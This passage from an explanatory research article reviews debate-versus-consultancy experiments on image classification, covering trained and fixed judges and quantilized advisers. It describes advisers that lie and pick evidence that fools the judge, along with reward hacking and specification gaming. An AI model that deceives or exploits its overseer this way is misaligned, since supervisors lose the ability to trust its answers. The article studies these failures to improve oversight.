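This is close to what the 2018 scoring with precommitment tested, since the honest debater had to beat all nine lies to win an image. If it beats them all both when moving first and when moving second, the truth-promotion likelihood for that image is 1. For the other images the likelihood is below 1, and calculating it also requires the results of debates between pairs of lies. With ten digits, that means playing 45 pairs instead of nine. The team lacked the computing power for this and left it for later, so they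 reported win rates in the 2018 style and warned that these are not estimates of the likelihood.

### Training a classifier from verdicts

The team's main practical contribution was to add a neural network that learns from the debates. It sees the whole image, and its only feedback is who won. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network looks at a digit and predicts a label.
2. Two search players debate the label, using six pixels. One defends it. The other doesn't have to name an alternative, as in the 2018 version without precommitment.
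3. The fixed judge looks at the six pixels. If the predicted label has the highest logit of all ten, the label wins.
4. If the label won, the program adjusts the network to make that label more likely for that image. If it lost, the program changes nothing.

The program never compares the network's predictions with the correct labels, which affect the network only through the judge's earlier training. After its own training, the network answers alone. *My personal research agenda* argues that experiments should measure debate by the answers a trained network gives on its own, because an opponent kept on after training might persuade the judge to reject honest answers.

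Training was stable, and the network's accuracy ended up significantly higher than the honest win rate in the debates it learned from. The team thinks this was probably because some of the judge's errors cancelled out.

The 2018 judge shows how that could work. Given six random pixels, it ranks the true digit first 59.4% of the time. The other 40.6% is split among nine wrong digits, an average of about 4.5% each, so a correct prediction wins about 13 times as often as an average wrong one. Over thousands of similar images, the network can learn which label usually wins and give that label every time. The errors cancel only if they are scattered. If the judge consistently mistakes a certain style of 4 for a 9, the network will learn to call it a 9.

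On digits, most errors do seem to be scattered. In the 2026 rerun, the fixed judge's accuracy rose from 60.6% to 93.5% when the researchers averaged its output over every possible set of four patches. The judge improved just by seeing the same image many times, without anyone having to choose the evidence well.

The team could run only 100 rollouts a move during training, too few for a player to try every available pixel of a typical digit even once. They acknowledged that players this weak probably give results similar to debates with random moves, which makes it hard to credit debate with the network's success. They inferred the similarity from their win-rate curves and didn't test it directly by training a second network on verdicts from random pixels and comparing the two.

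They expected much stronger players to produce a significantly better classifier, again because the honest win rate rises with search. But the network also learns from debates over its wrong predictions, in which stronger search helps a player defend a false label. The honest win rate doesn't measure how often that defence succeeds. If deeper search let a defender convince the judge more reliably that 4s were 9s, the resulting errors would be less scattered and harder for the network to average away.

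The opponent also differs from the one in the table of answers, because it never commits to an answer of its own. The honest debater did worst under this condition in 2018. The team chose this version because it was simpler to program and needed one debate per prediction instead of nine.

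## The 2026 rerun with trained judges: debate against a single adviser

The 2018 and 2019 experiments never tested a single adviser, so they could not show whether having an opponent helped. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026 with code under the GitHub account emparu, compares debate with a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. It also trains the judge on the kind of evidence the players will show it. With these judges, debate did no better than consultancy, and consultancy did slightly better on handwritten digits.

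### The images and the judge

The researchers shrink each image a little and divide it into 36 square patches. The judge sees four of them, in any of the 58,905 possible combinations, and the program blacks out the rest. The judge, again a small neural network, assigns a probability to each of ten classes.

The images come from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers use each collection in two versions, raw and whitened. Whitening removes the easiest clues. Most handwritten 1s are bright in the middle and most 0s are dark there, so one central patch of a raw digit helps a lot in identifying it. To whiten the digits, the researchers shift and rescale the images of each class until all ten classes have the same average image, every pixel varies by the same amount, and no two pixels are correlated. A linear classifier,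 which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, then gets only 10% right, because the classes now differ only in more complicated patterns.

| Images | Judge with four random patches | Classifier with the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 70.9% |
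| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 69.6% |

Oddly, whitening makes clothing easier for a classifier that sees the whole image. The program whitens each class with a different transformation, and a good classifier can probably detect which one it used. Whitened clothing is an artificial puzzle, since the program has to know an image's class before whitening it. It is still a useful test, because the difference between the two columns is larger than for any other images except the whitened digits.

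Four patches can close almost all of that gap. For each image, the researchers found the four patches that made the judge most confident in the whole-image classifier's answer. With those patches, the judge came within 0.2 points of the classifier on digits and clothing, and within 2.3 points on photographs. So good evidence almost always exists, but a player trying only to win may have no reason to show it.

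### One adviser or two debaters

In consultancy, the adviser is free to lie. It chooses whichever combination of a class and four patches the judge will score highest.

In debate, the first debater names a class, and the players then take turns revealing the four patches. They reveal two at a time in the 2-turn game and one at a time in the 4-turn game. The first debater may lie, whereas in the 2018 experiment one player always had the true digit.

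Both debaters use minimax. To plan a 2-turn game, the first debater takes a class, say 5, and a pair of patches, and finds the reply that would hurt it most. It does this for other pairs and keeps the pair whose worst reply does the least damage. It then repeats this for the other nine classes and names the class with the best result.

A computer can search every line of play while the judge stays the same, but here the judge changes after each small batch of images. The players therefore search a random sample of moves, and every protocol gets 1,296 judge evaluations per image:

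- The adviser in consultancy tries 1,296 random sets of four patches.
- The first debater in the 2-turn game tries 36 pairs, with 36 possible replies to each.
- The players in the 4-turn game consider six patches at each turn, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 lines of play.

These budgets allow equal computation but don't give the players equal choice. The adviser picks the best of 1,296 complete sets. The first debater in the 2-turn game picks the best of 36 pairs, and its opponent controls the other half of the evidence. The samples also cover 2.2% of all possible sets in consultancy, but only 0.37% of the 2-turn games and 0.09% of the 4-turn games.

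The researchers accept that an opponent's patches may be less informative than an adviser's, but argue that a good protocol should still get more out of the same amount of evidence, or there would be little point in using it. They suggest a future test in which the first debater reveals three patches and the opponent only one.

They score debates in three ways:

- With a pure critic, the opponent names no class and simply tries to lower the judge's score for the first debater's class.
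- With an early rival, the opponent names a class as soon as it knows the first debater's, before anyone reveals a patch. The first debater's payoff is the score for its own class minus the score for the opponent's.
- With a late rival, the payoff is the same difference, but the opponent waits until all four patches are visible before naming a class.

The pure critic has an easy job because it never has to defend an alternative. This can make the judge underconfident in a correct answer. The other two rules make criticism riskier by forcing the opponent to offer an answer too.

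Suppose the first debater names 5, and the final scores are 0.6 for 5 and 0.3 for 6. Against a pure critic, its payoff is 0.6. Against an early rival, its payoff is 0.3 if the rival named 6 and zero if the rival also named 5. A late rival chooses after seeing the final scores, so it names 5 and the payoff is zero. If the first debater had named 6, the late rival would still have named 5, and the payoff would have been −0.3. Under the late-rival rule, the first debater's best possible payoff is therefore zero, which it gets only if its class ends up with the highest score.

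### How the judge learns

Training repeats four steps:

1. The players search for their best moves against the current judge.
2. The judge looks at the four patches they chose and gives each class a probability.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the judge to make the right class slightly more probable.
4. The players start again on new images, against the adjusted judge.

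If θ stands for the judge's adjustable weights, training tries to minimise

L(θ) = average of ℓ(J(play(x, θ), θ), y)

over all training images. Here x is an image and y its correct label. The term play(x, θ) is the evidence that the players select, and J(play(x, θ), θ) is the judge's reading of it. The penalty ℓ, called cross-entropy, grows as the judge gives the correct label a lower probability. The weights θ appear twice because the judge interprets the evidence and, through its scores, also influences which evidence the players choose. Each adjustment takes account of the first role only and treats the chosen patches as fixed.

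The researchers argue that this process should be stable because only the judge learns. The players have no weights of their own, so there aren't two systems being trained against each other. A tiny change in the judge usually leaves the players' best moves the same, so treating those moves as fixed gives the correct direction for adjusting the judge. The researchers had no trouble with stability in practice.

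But the argument also implies a limit on what the judge can learn. An adviser switches from a lie to the truth only at the exceptional points where one move overtakes another, and the adjustments contain no information about those points. Training teaches the judge to read the evidence it is shown. It never directly rewards the judge for a policy that deters lying, so any deterrence is a by-product. The trained judges are therefore only roughly the best that networks of their size could be. The researchers acknowledge that a judge can get stuck well below the whole-image accuracy, at a point where training makes no further corrections.

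Each set of images has 13 trained judges: one for consultancy, six for debate (one for each combination of three scoring rules and two debate lengths), and six shuffled controls. An ordinary debate judge receives the patches in separate inputs, so it can tell which player revealed which. For a control, the program first puts the four patches in random order. Comparing a debate judge with its control therefore measures the value of knowing who revealed each patch. Both kinds of game have an opponent, so only the comparison with consultancy can measure the value of having one.

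### A judge that sees only the patches

In the first set of experiments, the judge does not know which class either player named, as in 2018. These are the results on raw digits:

| Protocol | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy, shuffled | Selection accuracy | Selection accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – | – | – |
| Pure critic, 2 turns | 92.3% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
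| Pure critic, 4 turns | 85.2% | 73.7% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Early rival, 2 turns | 58.4% | 57.9% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Early rival, 4 turns | 58.6% | 57.8% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Late rival, 2 turns | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 92.1% |
| Late rival, 4 turns | 81.4% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 86.4% |

Consultancy has the highest judge accuracy, 3.5 points above the best debate, and also the highest selection accuracy. The two measures are the same for consultancy because the adviser names the class that its patches make the judge rank first. The researchers consider selection accuracy more important because the first debater answers alone after training.

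A trained judge may do so well with one adviser because it can learn what honest evidence usually looks like. The clearest patches of a 5 tend to be very convincing evidence for a 5. The judge can therefore learn that an adviser who shows only patches that would fit several digits probably had nothing better, and so do part of the opponent's job itself. Human judges in consultancies have had more trouble with this. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An adviser in the image game can withhold a patch but can't obscure it with talk, and the judge trains on thousands of the adviser's attempts.

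In the early-rival results, the judge is right only about 58% of the time, slightly less than with random patches, even though the first debater names the right digit 93.8% of the time in the 2-turn game. This happens because both debaters may name the same class. If the first debater names 5 and the image shows such a clear 5 that any other answer would lose, the opponent does best to name 5 too. The payoff is then zero whatever patches they reveal, so neither has a reason to pick informative ones, and the judge sees what are in effect random patches.

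The first debater still has a reason to name the true digit, because if it names a false one, the opponent can name the true one and beat it. Nearly all of the pressure to be honest therefore comes from the choice of answers, before anyone has shown a patch. The answers this debate produces are among the best in the table, but a researcher who looked only at the judge's accuracy would call it a failure. Judge accuracy is clearly misleading here, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have argued more generally that it is the wrong measure for comparing oversight protocols.

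The failure matters beyond image games because the 2018 proposal also lets both debaters give the same answer. The researchers advise against fixing it by making the debaters disagree, because there is no reliable way to tell whether two answers to an open-ended question really differ, and a crude measure of similarity could cause its own problems in training. They prefer the late-rival rule, which still lets the opponent end up agreeing with the first debater, but only after both have had a reason to choose their patches carefully.

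That rule fixes the evidence problem, raising the judge's accuracy from 58.4% to 87.8% in the 2-turn game. However, selection accuracy falls from 93.8% to 88.1%, and the pure critic does better than the late rival on both measures. One possible reason is that the first debater gets the same reward for a narrow win as for a clear one in a late-rival debate, whereas against a pure critic it always gains from making its case stronger.

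In the pure-critic and late-rival games, judges that knew who had revealed each patch were more accurate than their shuffled controls, by 1 to 11.5 points. The researchers take this as a sign that a judge benefits from knowing that its evidence comes from opponents. They also note that the judge, which doesn't know what the first debater has claimed, may instead use that debater's patches to guess the claim and then agree with it.

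Selection accuracy, which the researchers consider the most important measure, gives another reason for doubt. Shuffling the patches raised it in four of the six games, by as much as 4 points. By this measure, knowing who had shown each patch did not generally help the judge.

### A judge that also sees the claim

In real use, a supervisor would normally know what answer it was judging. In the second set of experiments, the judge therefore sees the first debater's class, and the opponent's class if the opponent has one. The table shows judge accuracy on raw digits and whitened clothing.

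| Protocol | Digits | Digits, shuffled | Whitened clothing | Whitened clothing, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | – | 75.5% | – |
| Pure critic, 2 turns | 93.3% | 94.1% | 75.3% | 75.9% |
| Pure critic, 4 turns | 88.9% | 87.9% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Early rival, 2 turns | 94.0% | 93.3% | 76.1% | 74.3% |
| Early rival, 4 turns | 88.3% | 88.1% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Late rival, 2 turns | 94.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
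| Late rival, 4 turns | 88.8% | 87.6% | 66.8% | 66.0% |

Selection accuracy is within 0.13 points of judge accuracy in every case. The judge has learned to nearly always adopt the first debater's claim.

The adviser's claims are mostly true. It can see the whole image and could always name the right class, but it will name a wrong one if that scores higher. If the judge believed every claim, all ten classes would score equally well and the adviser could pick any of them. The judge would then often be wrong, and training would make it less trusting. It ends up believing a claim unless the patches count against it. When the judge can recognise a lie, the adviser scores higher by telling the truth. With only four patches, the judge can't recognise every lie, so the adviser still tells lies that the judge can't detect.

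The results show little sign that an opponent reduces the number of lies that get through, though it ought to, by revealing patches that contradict them or by naming a better answer. The 2-turn debates on digits reach between 93.3% and 94.1%, compared with 94.4% for consultancy. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about half a point, because MNIST has 10,000 test images. On whitened clothing, the early-rival debate beats consultancy by 0.6 points, but the margin on each figure there is about 0.8 points. Every figure also comes from a single trained judge, so another run could easily reverse the order.

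The digits alone would be weak evidence against debate. Consultancy already comes within 5 points of a classifier that sees the whole image, so an opponent has few lies left to prevent. Whitened clothing is a tougher test because consultancy falls more than 21 points short of the classifier, which leaves much more room for improvement. Debate still did not improve on consultancy there.

The researchers conclude that, with these images and networks, a claim that survives an opponent's two patches is not significantly more reliable than one that a single adviser supports with four. They say that larger judges or harder images might change this. The result doesn't contradict the complexity theory. A trained debate judge could learn to ignore the opponent's patches, so ideally debate should do at least as well as consultancy with two patches, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will beat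 consultancy with four. Recognising a shirt may also be a poor test of what opponents add in theory, because a few well-chosen patches can be enough to identify it without anyone having to check them against every possible reply.

Debate has beaten consultancy in experiments on hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains that debate can win by revealing passages the judge needs to see. An image with 32 hidden patches poses a similar problem, so the information gap alone doesn't make debate better. But the text experiments often assigned the consultant a false answer, and their judges usually hadn't trained on thousands of that consultant's attempts to persuade them.

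The early-rival debate no longer collapses when the judge can see the claims. Both debaters may still name the same digit and reveal uninformative patches, but the judge can now accept the answer they agree on. The shuffled controls are also closer to the ordinary judges than before. This fits the suspicion that the earlier judges were using the order of the patches to guess the claim, but doesn't prove it, because the judges that see the claim also have a smaller image network.

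The 2-turn debates beat the 4-turn ones by about 5 points on digits and 9 on whitened clothing, and the researchers found no clear explanation. Extra turns aren't always harmful, though. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained language models through debates before an AI judge, which was deliberately weakened in some runs. When a rebuttal followed the answer and criticism, a model trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

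The limited search may explain the result in the image game. When players searched every possible move against a fixed judge, the two game lengths gave almost equal results on digits. With sampled moves, a single important patch appears in at least one of the first debater's 36 pairs about 87% of the time. In the 4-turn game, the first debater considers only six patches on its opening move, and they include the important one about 16% of the time. It also considers only six on its second move. Both players will often miss the best patches, so the judge receives evidence closer to a random selection. Running the 4-turn game with a larger sample would test this directly.

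### Asking the judge whether the claim is right

The researchers also trained a judge to assess a claim instead of classifying the image. The judge gave a single number, its confidence that the first debater's claim was correct, and the players competed to raise or lower that number.

Selection accuracy collapsed, and ten of the 13 judges ended with first debaters who were right between 9.8% and 10.3% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The other three, all with a pure critic, reached 20.4% at best. Yet the judge's training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, fell steadily throughout, so anyone watching only the loss would have thought training was going well.

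The judge can do its own task well even if the players' answers are worthless. Suppose one claim in ten is true and the judge gives every claim a 10% chance. Its confidence is right on average, and its cross-entropy is about 0.33, less than half the 0.69 it would get by answering 50% every time. But this judge scores all ten classes equally, so the first debater gains nothing by choosing the true one. Feedback that a claim is false also gives the judge little information about which class is right, whereas a judge that classifies the image gets the right class as feedback every time, whatever the players claimed.

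The researchers conclude that experimenters should train a judge on exactly what the protocol is supposed to produce, which here is the right class. Similarly, they advise asking language models that judge without special training how likely each debater's answer is to be the single correct one, rather than who won the debate.

It is less clear how to follow this advice when there are too many possible answers to list, as with an open-ended question. One suggestion is to have the judge estimate the probability that each debater's answer is correct and use reinforcement learning to reward accurate estimates. The researchers haven't tested this.

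### One extra bit per patch

The players in these games show evidence but never argue about it. To test a very simple form of argument, the researchers let a player attach a 0 or a 1 to each patch it revealed, with neither symbol having any meaning at the start. If the symbols helped, it would suggest that the players were doing some of the judge's work and passing on the results.

The researchers used the late-rival rule on whitened clothing images and raw photographs, with a judge that could see the claims. For every game with the extra bits, they trained another judge on the same game without them. The players searched the same number of patch sets in both versions. If a judge learned to ignore the bits, the bits would give the players no reason to choose different patches, and the two versions should score the same apart from differences between training runs.

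| Selection accuracy | Clothing, no bits | Clothing, with bits | Photographs, no bits | Photographs, with bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 73.6% | 72.5% | 44.9% | 44.7% |
| Debate, 2 turns | 71.6% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 45.7% |
| Debate, 4 turns | 63.8% | 63.8% | 44.0% | 44.3% |

The bits made almost no difference. The largest change was a drop of about one point for consultancy on clothing. On photographs, 2-turn debate without bits scored one point higher than consultancy with an equally large search, but the researchers estimate that this difference is not statistically significant.

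The players used the bits, and the judge responded to them. In the debates, the four bits together carried between 3.3 and 3.7 bits of information out of a possible four. Most of this was redundant, because each of the first debater's bits largely signaled which class that debater had named, which the judge could already see. Once the claim was known, a bit in the debates revealed less than 2% of what it could have about the true class.

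This is good evidence that these bits didn't help these judges, but weak evidence about arguments in general. Just naming one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, and each debater had only two. Two bits are too few to explain why a sleeve belongs to a coat and not a pullover. The researchers add that their training method might not have found a clever way to use the bits even if one existed.

### Whether to train the judge

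All these results depend on correcting the judge with true labels, which a real supervisor would not have. For that reason, Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that training the judge jointly with the debaters would be "particularly bad as a test of debate".

A developer who had the correct answers could train a system on them directly and skip the debate. In the digit game, a classifier trained on labelled whole images is more accurate than any protocol in the 2026 rerun. If someone corrects the judge after every mistake, its success may also come more from the corrections than from the debate.

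The 2026 rerun tests why debate works when it does. If debate beats consultancy with an untrained judge, the opponent may be exposing lies in the way the complexity theory describes, or it may just be keeping the adviser from using strange combinations of patches that happen to fool the judge network. Results from an untrained judge can't distinguish these explanations. Training should remove many of the network's weaknesses, so if debate still wins with a trained judge, the second explanation becomes much less likely.

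Against a judge trained only on random patches, debate between perfect players beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points of selection accuracy. With trained judges, that advantage disappeared. The opponent had apparently been compensating for the judge's weaknesses, which mattered less once training had removed them.

The researchers don't present training the judge as a realistic way to supervise advanced AI. They note that human judgment can be trained only so far, and that trying to go further could create new alignment problems. They cite an earlier example of a trained judge from a 2023 Anthropic progress update by Radhakrishnan, in which the judge learned to answer questions about long texts from the debaters' arguments while the debaters were training too.

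The 2018 and 2026 judges both learned from labelled training images, and both experiments reported results on other images, whose labels the judge had never used. The main difference is that the 2018 judge practised on random pixels, while the 2026 judges practised on evidence that players had chosen. A comparable human supervisor would first practise on debates about questions with known answers, then move on to questions without them. Irving and colleagues suggest that teaching and practice might make people better judges. Their objection rules out correcting a judge on the questions it is supposed to settle, but it is much weaker against practice on other questions.

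Practice debates help a judge only if they resemble the real ones. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), which uses debate to detect scam videos, describes a small-scale version of this problem. A judge trained only on arguments written by a teacher model may face different arguments from the debater it meets in use. The researchers therefore split their training videos in two, train a debater on each half, and have it argue about the other half. The judge then learns partly from debates about videos the debater has not trained on. This works because they have labels for both halves. With a system that knows more than any person, people could label only the questions they could answer, and the debaters might behave differently on the rest.

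A supervisor also can't assume that an untrained judge's mistakes will average out, as many of the 2019 classifier's mistakes seem to have done. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a system learns. They criticise earlier theory for analysing the game with a known judge and largely ignoring debate's role as a training method. They also show that in some cases adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge, which makes the tie in the image game less surprising than the original complexity analogy might suggest.

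Human supervisors fall somewhere between the two kinds of judge. They can learn from practice, but they will keep some biases that an adviser could exploit. If an opponent helps mainly by making those biases harder to exploit, it could still be useful to human supervisors, even though it gave a well-trained network no measurable benefit.

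## The 2026 rerun with a fixed judge: what happens as the arguers get stronger

With a judge trained only on random patches, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points when the players were perfect. The researchers also weakened the players step by step, by turning them into quantilizers, while keeping that judge fixed. The comparison shows whether debate wins because it produces better answers or because a strong adviser in consultancy produces worse ones.

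### What a quantilizer is

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, as an alternative to maximisers, which are systems that always take the highest-scoring action. A maximiser goes wrong when the score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

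A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution and picks from it at random. It copies the base distribution when q = 1 and becomes a maximiser as q shrinks towards zero.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Throwing away everything outside the top fraction q scales up the probability of whatever remains by at most 1/q, so

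Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top hundredth has at most 100 times. This holds for every measure of cost, including those nobody specified. A maximiser has no such limit, because it can put all its probability on an action that the base distribution almost never picks. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score.

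Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score differed from the real goal. In a pinball game, for example, a maximiser could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better on the real goal than the maximiser in all three tasks. However, a quantilizer clearly beat imitation of the human players in only one task, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

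### Weakening the adviser and the debaters

In the image game, the base distribution is a completely random choice, and k is the number of options a player keeps. The adviser in consultancy considers all 58,905 possible masks, meaning sets of four visible patches, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each of the ten classes, it ranks the masks by the score that the judge would give that class.
2. It averages the scores of the best k masks for each class.
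3. It claims the class with the highest average.
4. It shows the judge one mask, picked at random from the best k for that class.

With k = 1, this is the perfect adviser. With k = 58,905, the ranking makes no difference, so the adviser claims the class with the highest average over all masks and shows a random mask. With k = 589, about 1% of the total, each mask is at most about 100 times as likely to appear as it would be under random choice.

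In debate, each player ranks its moves by the result it expects from them, then picks at random among the best k. A program calculates these expectations by working backwards from the judge's final scores, averaging over the best k moves at each turn. The first debater chooses from 630 pairs of patches in the 2-turn game and from 36 single patches on its opening move in the 4-turn game. The opponent is always a pure critic.

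The researchers did not randomise the claim itself. A weak player that picked a class at random would be right about 10% of the time whatever the evidence, and the experiment would then measure careless answering instead of weaker selection of evidence.

A weak player of this kind picks its moves carelessly, but it accounts perfectly for how carelessly both players will pick later, so it is not much like a novice. The researchers concede that this makes their players less human-like as the number of turns grows.

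Intermediate strengths are also harder to compare between protocols than random or perfect play, because the limits on how much likelier each move can become multiply over successive moves. If both players in the 4-turn game keep the best six patches at every turn, each move can be about six times as likely as under random play, but a complete line of play can be more than a thousand times as likely. MIRI notes a related weakness, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

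### An example with four masks

Suppose an image shows a 4, only 4 and 9 are plausible, and there are just four possible masks. The scores below are invented.

| Mask | Judge's score for 4 | Judge's score for 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Mask D happens to show only those parts of the 4 that look like a 9. The adviser's choice depends on how many masks it keeps for each class:

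| k | Average for 4 | Average for 9 | Adviser's claim | Chance that the judge ranks 4 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 4 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 4 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 9 | 0% |

The adviser tells the truth until it is strong enough to pick out mask D every time. As the adviser gets stronger, the judge's accuracy first improves and then collapses. It improves at first because a slightly stronger adviser with a true claim avoids mask D.

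When an opponent is added, the first debater chooses either the pair A and B or the pair C and D, and the opponent chooses which mask of that pair the judge sees. A debater who claims 9 needs mask D, but if it chooses C and D, the opponent picks C, where 9 scores only 0.30. If the debater claims 4 and chooses A and B, it scores at least 0.70 whichever mask the opponent picks. The perfect debater therefore tells the truth about this image, although the perfect adviser lies about it.

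### What happened on the six sets of images

The table shows selection accuracy, or how often the adviser or first debater names the right class. At the weakest setting, consultancy and debate produce the same answers, so they share a column.

| Images | Weakest setting | Perfect adviser | Perfect debate, 2 turns | Perfect debate, 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
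| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 40.3% |

On every set of images, the adviser's answers got worse as it grew stronger, by 3.1 points on digits and by as much as 22.8 points on whitened digits. The decline was almost steady, and the adviser was never more than 0.17 points better than at its weakest. On whitened clothing, the perfect adviser was right only 50.6% of the time, while the judge alone was right 55.6% of the time with four random patches.

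Debate results changed much less than consultancy results as the arguers got stronger. With perfect debaters, they ranged from 4.0 points below their starting level on whitened photographs to 1.8 points above it on digits. Most of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from the decline in consultancy results. On three of the six sets, perfect debaters led to worse answers than the weakest debaters did.

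In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's own accuracy often rose and then fell as the adviser got stronger. On whitened digits it began at 58.0%, climbed to 79.5% as the adviser learned to pick clearer patches, then fell to 72.0% as the adviser began to exploit the judge's errors. Four other sets showed the same rise and fall, peaking 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. On ordinary digits accuracy rose all the way. An experimenter who watched only the verdicts would have kept strengthening the adviser while its answers were getting worse.

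### The average that debate hardly beats

The weakest setting does surprisingly well given that nobody selects any evidence. Its answer is the class with the highest average score over all 58,905 masks. On digits, this averaging cancels enough of the judge's scattered errors to raise its accuracy from 60.6% to 93.5%.

This makes debate's results look much less impressive. Even at its best strength on each set, with both players given the same number of moves, debate beat the average by only 2.9 points on whitened clothing, 1.9 on digits and less than one point on the other four. Luck also helped debate somewhat, because the researchers chose the best of dozens of settings after seeing the results. On photographs, debate reached 49.5% at its best, while four ideally chosen patches would have brought the judge to about 70%.

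No person could judge all 58,905 masks of one image, but a developer wouldn't need that many. In a related run with a different judge network, averaging over 256 random masks gave 64.4% on whitened clothing, compared with 64.6% for all the masks. The averaging could also happen during training. The system would name a class, a program would show the judge one random mask, and the judge's score would be the system's reward. Over many images, the system should learn to give the answer with the highest average score. The classifier in the 2019 replication learned from noisy verdicts in much the same way.

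The researchers conclude that, with an untrained judge, the opponent acts mostly as a regularizer, a machine learning term for something that keeps a system from optimising too hard against a flawed target. An adviser can search all the masks for one that fools the judge. A debater controls only half of the patches, so it can rarely reach such a mask when its opponent is working against it. On this reading, debate preserves the accuracy the judge already has on average but adds little to it. If the opponent were exposing lies, as in the complexity theory, debate should beat that average by a wide margin.

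The results with trained judges support this reading, since an opponent gave no clear benefit once training had made the judge harder to exploit. But they also show that chosen evidence can beat the random-mask average. With the network from the related run, a trained judge and an adviser that searched 1,296 masks reached 76.6% on whitened clothing, 12 points above that average. A 2-turn debate that searched only 256 masks reached 71.6%. On photographs, both protocols stayed within about a point of the average. The fixed judge may therefore be part of the reason debate didn't rise far above the average, because a judge that treats chosen patches as random ones can't make full use of them.

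Protection against exploitation is still worth having. In this game, a developer could get most of the benefit by making the adviser as weak as possible. But a real supervisor wouldn't have the correct labels, so they couldn't tell that this setting is best, and they may have no convenient way to limit how hard a system optimises. Debate gave roughly the same accuracy at every strength, so a supervisor using it wouldn't need to find the best strength.

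### When one player is stronger

The researchers also set the two debaters' strengths separately. In the 2-turn game, a stronger opponent made the first debater's answers slightly more accurate on all six sets. In the 4-turn game, it did so on five sets and made no difference on the sixth, whitened photographs.

The judge's accuracy moved in the opposite direction, rising when the first debater was stronger and falling when the opponent was. If the first debater's claim is true, as it usually is on digits, the opponent can lower its score only by revealing patches that confuse the judge. In the 4-turn game between perfect players, the first debater named the right digit 95.3% of the time, but the judge ranked that digit first only 89.9% of the time. Judge accuracy was highest with a nearly perfect first debater and a much weaker opponent. The researchers did not regard such lopsided games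 as debates, so they left them out of their main comparison.

A stronger opponent helped only slightly, which suggests that much of debate's protection may come from the first debater losing control of some of the evidence, whoever gains it. Even an opponent that plays at random takes half of the patches out of the first debater's control. An adviser that chose two patches while a program added two random ones might therefore be nearly as honest as a debater facing a perfect critic, with a simpler setup. This is closer to the researchers' reading than to the idea that a skilled opponent wins by finding the flaw in a lie.

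### Where random evidence would not help

Random patches work well here because most parts of an image give some information about the whole. A few pieces of a coat usually look a little more like a coat than a sandal. The researchers doubt that this holds in general. Random lines from a book would seldom help a reader answer a specific question, and the average reader might lean towards the wrong answer.

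Suppose a story has 1,000 lines and only one of them settles the question. Four random lines include it 0.4% of the time. The other 99.6% of the time, readers give the answer they would have guessed anyway. If they tend to guess wrong, averaging over more samples makes the wrong answer more certain. A debater who knows the story can reveal the right line. An adviser can too, but has no reason to if it gains more from a false answer.

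The six sets of images are only a weak test of this, because none of them comes close to the case of the book. Even on whitened photographs, the average was right 44.4% of the time, more than four times the rate of blind guessing. Debate's advantage over the average was no larger on photographs, where random patches are less informative, than on digits.

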